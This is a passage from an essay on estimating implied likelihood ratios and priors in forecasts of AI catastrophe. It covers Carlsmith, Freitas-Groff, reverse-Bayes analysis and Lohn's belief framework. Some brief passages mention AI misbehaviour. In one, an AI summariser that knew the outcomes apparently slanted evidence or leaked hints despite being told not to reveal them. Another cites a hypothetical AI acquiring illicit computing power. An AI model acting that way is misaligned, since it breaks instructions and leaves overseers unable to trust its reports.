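logit(posterior) = d × logit(prior) + b × log(likelihood ratio).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. A perfect Bayesian has d = 1 and b = 1, which turns the equation into the odds form of Bayes' rule. If b is below 1, the person underreacts to the evidence. If d is below 1, the person neglects the prior, which pulls every starting probability towards 50%.

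Suppose a forecaster has a prior of 1%, sees evidence with a true ratio of 10, and has d = 0.7 and b = 1. The prior odds are 1/99. Raising them to the power 0.7 gives 0.040, and multiplying by 10 gives posterior odds of 0.40, or a probability of 29%. The correct posterior probability is 9%. Dividing the forecaster's posterior odds by the prior odds gives an implied ratio of 40, even though the forecaster weighed the evidence correctly. The extra factor of 4 comes from underweighting the prior.

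In general,

implied ratio = (true ratio)^b × (prior odds)^(d − 1).

The second factor doesn't depend on the evidence. The table shows its size for d = 0.7 and for d = 0.93, a much milder neglect.

| Prior | Extra factor if d = 0.7 | Extra factor if d = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

The lower the prior, the more of a large implied ratio could be due to neglect of the prior. Augenblick and colleagues found only modest neglect when they repeated the card experiment with priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. Priors of 1 in a million are far outside that range, so the top row is an extrapolation. At the extreme, d = 0, the posterior doesn't depend on the prior at all, which is what Lewis suspected of MacAskill's estimate.

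The two errors can also cancel. If the forecaster with a prior of 1% had d = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the implied ratio would be 10, the correct value, because underreaction to the evidence would offset neglect of the prior. A single prior and posterior can't reveal this because they give one equation with two unknowns. Estimating d and b requires many updates by the same person or group, from different priors, on evidence of known strength.

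### People updating on advice from AI and news about it

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know how reliable a source is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this with 377 Americans, who each viewed up to 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, received an AI assistant's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and then estimated the probability again. This produced 60,252 pairs of priors and posteriors.

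On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the advice. They moved most when it contradicted a confident first answer, less when they had started near 50%, and hardly at all when it agreed with a confident first answer. A fixed likelihood ratio would produce a different pattern. For example, a ratio of 2 raises 50% by 17 points, to 67%, but raises 5% by only 4.5 points, to 9.5%. Grether's equation has the same shape whatever the values of d and b, and a generalised version of it fitted the data less well than two rival models in which people move part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the advice.

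The implied ratio of the same advice therefore depends on where the listener starts. For example, the same advice from an AI might move one person from 5% to 15%, an implied ratio of 3.4, and another from 50% to 57%, a ratio of 1.3 (invented numbers). Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants how often the AI was right, and those participants' answers followed the same pattern. If people respond to expert surveys about AI in the same way, sceptics who start very low will appear to treat a worrying survey as much stronger evidence than undecided people do.

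Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, applied a version of Grether's regression to news about AI. American students estimated the probability that they would earn more than the typical graduate's starting salary, read either an optimistic or a pessimistic extract from an article about ChatGPT and jobs, and then estimated it again. The weight on the prior, d, was 0.93. The weight on the evidence was 0.29 for good news and 0.74 for bad news.

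The regression requires the true likelihood ratio of a magazine article, which no one knows. Huseynov treated the magazine's 76% score from a fact-checking service as the probability that the article's signal was correct, which gives a ratio of 3.2. But a magazine can be accurate about AI and still provide almost no evidence about whether a particular student will be well paid, so the estimates of b are hard to interpret as underreaction. The gap between the estimates for good and bad news is more informative, because both used the same ratio. However, the regression excluded students whose beliefs moved in the "wrong" direction, leaving only 476 of 716. Some of those excluded may have disagreed about whether the good news was good for them.

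### Language models updating on new information

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared language models with the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They matched 1,613 forecasts with news articles published around the time of users' comments. They then asked each model for a probability with and without the news, and compared the change with the change in the crowd's forecast. The models' changes were generally too small. When the models stated probabilities, they agreed with the crowd about direction (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases.

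The test was somewhat unfair to the models. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a move from 60% to 65%, and a model that gave the same answer twice was marked wrong if the crowd had moved even slightly. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The crowd had also seen everything published since the question opened, whereas the models saw one item. But giving the models all the matched news didn't help, and it made the larger ones worse. All the models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

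Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold. Each model forecast four times, first with no information, then with neutral background, then a summary of the evidence, and finally further facts and analysis. Jenkins and Cardei measured updating by the slope of a line fitted to the probability each model assigned to the correct answer.

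This slope partly reflects how wrong the first forecast was. A model that starts at 90% on the correct answer has only 10 points left to gain. For four forecasts that never move away from the truth, the steepest possible slope comes from staying put for two forecasts and then jumping to 100%. That gives

maximum slope = 0.4 × (1 − starting probability of the correct answer),

which is 0.2 per step for a model that starts at 50% and 0.04 for one that starts at 90%. A model can therefore look unresponsive because it began with a good forecast. When Jenkins and Cardei allowed for the quality of the first forecast, the link between moving towards the truth early on and being accurate at the end became about three times as strong.

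Measuring updates in odds removes this ceiling. But it doesn't help if the model started at 90% because its forecast already reflected most of the evidence, since presenting the same evidence again should change the forecast little.

Jenkins and Cardei also found that the person or system that writes up the evidence can matter more than the one that reads it. Their experiment had two versions, and in only one of them did the AI that wrote the summaries have access to each question's outcome, which it was instructed not to reveal.

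| Who wrote the evidence | Average probability of the correct answer at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A writer who knew the outcome | 52% | 69% |
| A writer who didn't | 52% | 57% |

The models' slopes suggested that they were about four times as responsive to the informed writer as to the uninformed one, but an audit found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases. The informed writer may have chosen and worded true facts to favour the right answer, or the uninformed writer may have missed the facts that mattered. Forecasters who list their reasons after reaching a conclusion are in much the same position as the informed writer, so readers who find such a list persuasive should discount it.

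### Predictable updating

Some tests of updating need no true ratio. They rely on the coherence condition, that a forecaster must learn from evidence in the way they had planned to. If so, the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one, equals the probability they hold today. For evidence that may or may not appear,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E).

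*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the example of GPT-6, which was then years away. In the example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. To be consistent, they have to put the risk at 42% today (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). Carlsmith worries that people in this position say 10%, because a machine that doesn't exist yet doesn't frighten them, and then jump to 50% when they see it.

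Someone whose risk estimate rises by more than they predicted could lose money in a predictable way. Suppose they say today that a scary GPT-6 would put their risk estimate at 20%. They should then be happy to agree that, if GPT-6 turns out scary, they will sell a $30 ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. If GPT-6 does turn out scary and their estimate jumps to 50%, they have to sell the ticket for $30 when they value it at $50.

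The same condition limits how likely a forecast is to rise by a lot. Suppose a forecaster at 5% has a probability q of ever reaching 50%. If we stop following the forecast when it reaches 50%, the average final probability is at least q × 50%. Under the condition, that average must equal 5%, so q can't be more than 10%. In general, the chance of a probability ever growing x-fold is at most 1 in x.

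Carlsmith applies this rule to people who are dismissive of AI risk. One published estimate is 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. If seeing a better-than-expected model would raise their estimate to 1%, they must think such a model is almost impossible. Others say they will take the risk seriously once the argument appears in a leading journal. If they think publication is 10% likely and would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate today can't be below 0.1%. The rule applies equally to pessimists. Someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

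He also applies the rule to himself. His 2021 estimates implied a risk of only about 8% once sufficiently advanced AI existed, but he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that. He also should have thought it less than 50% likely that his 5% estimate would ever more than double, which it soon did.

A coherent forecaster can sometimes predict the likely direction of an update, contrary to a common belief. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. A sign a mile downstream will tell you if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will pass no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and lower it to zero, so the average of your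 possible future estimates is still 8%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can likewise expect to become more worried as it approaches. But the rise from 8% to 10% has an implied ratio of only 1.3, and a jump from 8% to 50% would need some further surprise.

The rule also assumes that the future estimate will respond sensibly to evidence. A nervous flyer who knows that a plane crash will seem more likely once on board shouldn't raise the estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more. He also warns against keeping an old estimate for the sake of consistency. If the old estimate was simply too low, the forecaster should admit it and raise the estimate.

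### Movement and uncertainty

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a related test in 2021, which Augenblick and colleagues use on betting and financial markets. It compares two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in probability

fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) at the start minus p(1 − p) at the end.

For a coherent forecaster, the squared change in a probability equals the fall in uncertainty, on average. Suppose a forecast moves from p to r, and uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p) before the update and r(1 − r) after it. Because the average of r is p, the average of (r − p)² is the average of r² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − r(1 − r), is the same. Intuitively, people who keep changing their minds should be learning something and so becoming more certain.

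More movement than expected suggests overreaction, and less suggests underreaction. Someone at 20% should expect total movement of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 before the answer arrives. Each switch between 20% and 30% adds 0.1² = 0.01, so sixteen switches reach that total and leave the forecaster back at 20%. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay reached a similar conclusion from the limits on single jumps, calculating that a coherent forecaster could give at most a 0.5% chance to making ten round trips between 20% and 30%. Six of Carlsmith's own mood swings between 1% and 10% would exceed the total movement a forecaster at 5% should expect (calculated here).

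Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to about 260,000 sporting events and to 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Long before the final result, when each day's news is weak evidence about it, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Near the end, when news is most informative, betting prices moved too little, and option prices moved too little or about the right amount. The same pattern appeared in the card experiment, although mistakes in these markets cost money.

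### What a series of AI forecasts would need

Both tests require repeated probabilities for one fixed claim, such as "AGI by the end of 2035". A series of median dates is not enough, because a coherent forecaster's median can move predictably. For example, a forecaster whose median is ten years away, and who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, will push the median back by a year for every year without AGI. The AI Futures Project's regular updates would be suitable only if each one gave a probability for the same date and milestone, and separated the effect of new evidence from that of a new forecasting model.

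The movement test needs many different events as well, because the two quantities are equal only on average. A hundred people forecasting the same milestone react to the same news, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred separate questions. Testers must also choose the forecast series in advance, since a collection of famous changes of mind will show too much movement.

More data can't make the test reliable for extinction forecasts, because nobody would survive to record the cases where extinction happened. Suppose many coherent forecasters start at 5%, each for a separate extinction danger, and learn the answer in one step. Those whose danger never arrives drop to zero, with movement of 0.0025 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.0475. Average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty only if the 5% of forecasts that jump to 100% are included. An analyst who saw only the forecasts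 that dropped to zero would wrongly conclude that forecasters underreact (calculated here). The test works better for milestones and for accidents that leave people alive to check the forecasts.

Carlsmith's test needs less historical data, but forecasters have to say in advance how likely some event is and what they would believe if it happened, as Rosenberg and colleagues' participants did for their cruxes. Asking those participants again in 2030 would show whether they updated by as much as they said they would.

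## What can be recovered when the prior is vague or only partly stated?

A reader who knows only roughly where a forecaster started can still calculate a range for the implied likelihood ratio. If the prior lies between a and b, with a the lower, the ratio lies between

odds(posterior) / odds(b) and odds(posterior) / odds(a).

A forecaster who started somewhere between 1% and 5% and finished at 10% must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio between 2.1 and 11. (Ratios in this section are calculated here unless another source is named.) The range is wide, but it shows that the evidence favoured the claim.

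One-sided statements can be enough to put a bound on the strength of the evidence. If someone used to think a claim less than 1% likely and now gives it 10%, the implied likelihood ratio is at least 11. If they went from "less than 1%" to "less than 10%", we can't infer a bound, because they may not have changed their estimate at all.

If the prior is known only to lie between a and b, the largest Bayes factor consistent with the forecast divided by the smallest is odds(b) / odds(a), whatever the posterior. Knowing the posterior exactly therefore doesn't make up for a vague prior.

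### Priors from reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for past events that resemble the arrival of AI more intelligent than humans, and estimated how often such events end in extinction. His prior for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined them. If a forecaster starts with a prior in this range and ends with a posterior of 5%, the evidence could range from 526 to 1 in favour of extinction to about 4 to 1 against it.

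The table gives his estimates for a fifty-year period. The last column shows the ratio needed to get from each class's average to 5%.

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Average | Ratio needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 1/1.4 |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 976 |
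| Earlier inventions that might have looked threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 73 |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 2.2 |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the first class, less to the known threats, and much less to the others. He finds the record of current AI systems particularly uninformative because they have killed so few people that no statistical curve fits the data.

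Choices made within a reference class matter as much as the choice between classes. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so he also divides the 50% by eight, which gives 6.25%. Dividing by the 450 or so species of primate instead gives 0.11%. These three priors use the same fossils and differ only in which animals count as newly intelligent. For a posterior of 5%, the 50% prior implies evidence of 19 to 1 against extinction, the 6.25% prior implies 1.3 to 1 against it, and the 0.11% prior implies 47 to 1 in favour.

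Inventions raise a similar problem. If n threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, Freitas-Groff's formula gives the next one a 1/(2n + 2) chance of causing it. Grouping the inventions into nine categories gives 5%, and counting about 80 of them separately gives 0.6%.

He also reports a narrower range of averages, from about 0.03% to 4%. For a posterior of 5%, the ratio is then between 175 and 1.3. Both averages come from the same estimates. The 4% is their arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the highest estimates, and the 0.03% is based on the geometric mean of their odds, which very low estimates pull down. If the only two priors were 0.01% and 10%, the arithmetic mean would be about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.3%.

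This range doesn't fit Carlsmith's 5%, even though the deadline is also 2070, because Carlsmith's figure includes futures in which people survive without power. Freitas-Groff expects the prior for existential catastrophe to lie between his figures for extinction and his figures for AI taking control of humanity's resources, which average 16% to 26%. If the prior were as high as the takeover figures, 5% would imply evidence of between 3.6 and 6.7 to 1 *against* catastrophe.

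The two estimates also cover different periods. Freitas-Groff's summary says "by 2070", but he counts fifty years from the invention of superhuman AI. Carlsmith's 5% allows for the chance that nobody builds it. If his first two premises are taken as true, Carlsmith's estimate rises to 9.9%, and the ratio is then between 2.6 and about 365.

Even if the prior could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, someone who puts extinction at 50% needs evidence favoring it by at least 5 to 1. They would need no evidence only if they based their prior on what humans did to large animals and ignored the other apes. Freitas-Groff offers his priors as a starting point and suggests then asking what odds ratio to assign to the intuitive arguments about AI.

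### Mixing priors

A forecaster who can't choose between two models can give each a weight and average their priors accordingly. Buck Shlegeris raised this possibility with MacAskill in a discussion of whether we live at the hinge of history. If MacAskill is 80% confident in a model that makes this almost impossible, Shlegeris argued, most of his probability for it should come from the 20% he gives to other models.

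Suppose that MacAskill's model gives a prior of 1 in 100 million, and that the remaining 20% of the weight goes to a model with a prior of 1%. The 1% is only an illustration. The blended prior is

0.8 × 0.00000001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Reaching 10% from there takes a likelihood ratio of 55 instead of 11 million.

| Weight on the 1% model | Blended prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
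| 20% | 0.2% | 55 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 11,100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 50 million | 5.6 million |
| None | 1 in 100 million | 11.1 million |

Even a one-in-a-million chance that the second model is right halves the evidence required. Ord and colleagues used a sum of the same form for risk reports that may contain a flaw. A tiny prior also results from an argument that could be wrong.

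The forecaster can make this update without abandoning MacAskill's model. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, a likelihood ratio of 55 raises the claim's probability to 10% but lowers the weight on his model only from 80% to 72%.

In a mixture of models, the one that gives the highest prior dominates, so anyone can reduce the burden of proof by adding a model with a high prior. Vasco Grilo met this problem when he estimated the yearly risk of a war causing human extinction. He fitted 111 types of distribution to historical war deaths and took the median result, about 6 in 100 trillion. The mean of just 34 of them would be about 6 in a million, almost all of it from a single distribution that gave a risk of 0.02%. Grilo thought it absurd for one doubtful model to raise the answer by eight orders of magnitude.

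That is a good reason not to give every model equal weight, but it doesn't justify using the median. Even if the doubtful model had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, it would contribute a risk more than 300,000 times Grilo's figure. He would have to be almost certain that the model is wrong to treat the median as a probability.

### Fixing the evidence and solving for the prior

Many forecasters never mention a prior, so there is nothing to put a range around. I. J. Good suggested using Bayes' theorem in reverse, working back from a final judgment to the prior it requires. Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis. For a forecast, the reader decides the largest likelihood ratio that the evidence could reasonably supply, L, and solves for the smallest prior that would justify the posterior q:

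smallest prior = 1 / (1 + L × (1 − q) / q).

| Largest plausible ratio | Smallest prior for 5% | Smallest prior for 10% | Smallest prior for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 191 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,901 | 1 in 901 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,001 | 1 in 9,001 | 1 in 1,001 |

Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within ten years, but stated no prior. If the evidence can multiply the odds by at most 100, the limit MacAskill estimated for a different claim, then Hubinger's estimate requires a prior of at least 1 in 901 (0.11%). Critics can discuss whether that is a reasonable prior without knowing how Hubinger reached the 10%.

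Freitas-Groff's averages for the ten years after superhuman AI arrives are about 0.007% and 1%. The higher one easily meets the requirement, but the lower one falls well short. A prior for the next ten calendar years should be lower than either, since both averages start from the arrival of superhuman AI. A reader who sees a 10% chance of a hidden flaw in the case for extinction should use a limit of 10, which raises the minimum prior required to 1 in 91, slightly above even the higher average.

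The same test works for very low estimates, with a limit on how strongly the evidence could count *against* extinction. If that limit is 100 to 1, Grilo's estimate of 1 in 10 million for the next decade only just passes, because moving from his mammal prior to that estimate takes the full 100 to 1. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 would need evidence of about 10,000 to 1 against extinction to agree with him.

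The method shows what prior the forecast requires, but it doesn't show what the forecaster believed beforehand. Its accuracy also depends on the limit L. If the reader sets L ten times too low, the required prior will be about ten times too high.

### Who sets the prior?

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, puts the burden of defending a starting point on longtermists, who think that improving the very long-term future should be a moral priority. He argues that claims such as the time of perils are implausible to begin with ("antecedent implausibility") and that their defenders have offered too little evidence for them ("insufficient evidence"). In Bayesian terms, he is saying that the prior is low and the likelihood ratio isn't large enough to make up for it.

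The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad, who often gets this reply, objects that the 1% comes without any new evidence. Anyone can name dramatic futures, Thorstad says, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give that one a probability below 10^-100. Rival futures can't all come true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and he concludes that a tiny probability is the default for any strong claim about the far future.

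Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for readers with roughly similar priors. He finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. He also complained that it is unfair to make people accept your prior unless they can argue at length for another. He would rather both sides step back to more neutral ground and offer each other reasons.

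Thorstad doesn't commit to a prior either. He finds it far from obvious that the strongest version of the time of perils deserves anything like 1%, but also not obvious that it should get 10^-5 or 10^-15. Reaching a posterior of 1% requires evidence of about 1,000 to 1 from a prior of 10^-5, and about 10 trillion to 1 from a prior of 10^-15.

His description of the claim helps narrow this down. The strong version has four parts: existential risk is now 10–20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years. If each part has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the whole has a chance of 0.8%. At 10% each, the whole has a chance of 1 in 10,000. For the whole to have a chance of 10^-15, each part would need a chance of about 1 in 5,600, or one of them would need an extraordinarily low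 chance. The last part is the obvious candidate for such a low chance, but a critic who assigns it one is also making a strong claim.

Thorstad is right that even a 1% prior needs justification, but his default depends on how finely someone divides the future. "Existential risk will eventually become very low" is one of two possibilities, while the same idea with exact dates and rates is one of millions. Someone who starts from the fine division will think the claim needs enormous evidence, while someone who starts from the coarse one will not. Giving and defending a prior for each part of the claim avoids this problem.

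Extremely small priors cause a further difficulty. One of Grilo's critics was suspicious of his figure of 6 in 100 trillion because it would take an absurdly large update to reach any risk that seemed reasonable in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. Raising it to a yearly risk of just 1 in a million takes a likelihood ratio of about 16 million. Grilo answered that the figure came from historical data and was not his best guess, so Carlsmith's rule about how much a forecast can be expected to rise didn't apply to it. That answers the charge of overconfidence, but the figure still can't serve as the prior when calculating how strong someone's evidence must be, because nobody believes it.

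Gregory Lewis made a related point against MacAskill. Before anyone had studied nuclear winter, a philosopher could have argued from the vast number of future people that it was almost certainly not a serious danger, since otherwise the present would be too influential. Lewis thought an argument must be flawed if it can settle a question about the climate by counting future people. He added that if events keep happening that a prior gave one-in-a-million odds, that prior should lose credibility to any rival under which they were likely. In a mixture, this happens automatically, because the evidence shifts weight to the models that predicted it.

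### What if no evidence can move the prior?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that the dispute over priors may never end. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same value given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, although nobody has seen it happen, because measurements of orbits bear directly on it. According to the essay, the chance of AI doom is not canonical because optimists and pessimists can both account for everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio between their theories is therefore about 1, so each side keeps its original prior.

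The essay compares a framework to a programming language. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another gets about a thousandth of its prior weight, and a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. Two perfectly rational people could therefore start with very different odds. If they agree about the likelihoods, the ratio between their odds stays the same however much evidence they see.

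They may also disagree about which way the evidence points, as Anna and Ben did about the accident. An AI model that finds many unknown security flaws might convince one person that AI is getting out of control and another that regulation is coming, so more such news can widen their disagreement.

One commenter responded with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants see a moon-sized rock approaching, they can use physics to predict what will happen. People who argue about AI likewise rely on testable beliefs about algorithms, economics and politics, so the commenter thought an ideal reasoner could settle the matter with existing information. The author replied that the inhabitants know how meteors work, whereas people disagree about how AI would cause a disaster, and that unlimited thinking can't replace evidence that distinguishes the theories.

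The author's reply holds for theories that have made identical predictions, but the essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors intact. A theory that gives AI a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year would have only a 1 in 23,000 chance of a thousand safe years, so such a record would be overwhelming evidence against it. The only theories it wouldn't count against are those that ruled out the danger appearing within the thousand years.

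A second argument in the essay is that no finite stretch of history can show that humanity has *permanently* lost its potential, because it might still recover later. Any computable rule for sorting simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" will therefore misjudge some of them, and two people with different rules will be forecasting different events. This is a problem for forecasts of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but not for forecasts of "extinction by 2100", which will be true or false by the deadline.

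The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that must come before the catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own. Rosenberg and colleagues tried something similar with the cruxes in their study of AI risk, except that each participant could choose a different event.

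The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are just as pessimistic about priors, for simpler reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or industrial accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Since little evidence can change anyone's mind, they suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the priors people had when they joined the field.

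A good track record can't establish that a forecaster's very low probabilities are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. So a forecaster could report every one-in-a-million risk as 1%, overstating the odds by a factor of about 10,000, without anyone noticing.

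Freitas-Groff accepts that people can argue endlessly about reference classes, but thinks it useful to see which ones a high or low estimate relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about basing laws on such priors, and a range that spans a factor of 2,000 in odds is a poor basis for one. But a reader can still use that range to see what someone has to believe to reach 50%, so the two positions are compatible.

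### Alternatives to a single number

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report before publication, objected to giving a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50% for heads, although people know much more about the first. Halpern would represent uncertainty about AGI with a set of probability distributions, each with a weight that changes with new evidence, and would then choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret.

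Davidson's published response shows how the choice of decision rule can matter. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Under one of five equally weighted distributions AGI is near, and under the other four it is far away. The expected value of investing is then 3/5, so maximising expected value favours not investing. Halpern's rule favours investing, because the greatest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing. Evidence of 2 to 1 that AGI is near would make the expected values equal.

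A forecaster who uses a set of priors doesn't have to choose one arbitrarily. But if every prior in the set gives the evidence the same likelihood ratio, the ratio between the highest and lowest odds stays the same after updating. For example, a likelihood ratio of 10 turns a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 into a range of about 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 3.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for the evidence on each side separately. For example, a die might have three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces nobody has seen. The degree of *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star. The *plausibility* is 4/6, because four faces have or could have a star. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces.

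Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

This offers a way to recover the strength of someone's evidence without knowing their prior. Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn uses to combine experts, can also combine an expert's three numbers with a reader's prior. It multiplies the reader's odds by

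(C + I) / (N + I),

which therefore acts as a likelihood ratio. The table applies this to three meanings that Lohn suggests the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study might have had in mind when they gave a 25% risk of catastrophe.

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Lohn's probability | Factor for the reader's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% | 1/3 |
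| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 0.998 |
| 25% | 0 | 75% | 100% | 1.33 |

In the first row, the group has fairly good evidence against catastrophe. In the second, it has almost no evidence either way, so a reader has little reason to change their own prior. The third row represents people who say "probability" but mean belief. They have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and applying the formula for probability to this gives certainty, which nobody would accept.

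Lohn also notes that the concerned group and the sceptics could have the same degree of belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and still give probabilities of 25% and 0.1%, if the sceptics had more evidence against it and admitted less ignorance. With Lohn's numbers, a reader would multiply their own odds by about 1 for the concerned group's evidence and by about 1/2 for the sceptics'. The evidence would then differ only by a factor of 2, although the odds the two groups gave differ by a factor of 333. Nobody asked the participants for their degrees of belief or ignorance, so this shows only what is possible.

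The method's rules for combining experts can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, as Lohn acknowledges, and forecasters have had less practice at judging belief than at judging probability. The method also doesn't remove priors, since Lohn notes that, to a Bayesian, ignorance here works like a prior of 50%. If two independent experts put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and claim no ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into 4.2%, because it treats any estimate below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. But if both experts had started from a prior of 1%, their estimates would represent evidence of 17 to 1 and 25 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, and combining that evidence with the same prior would give 81%.
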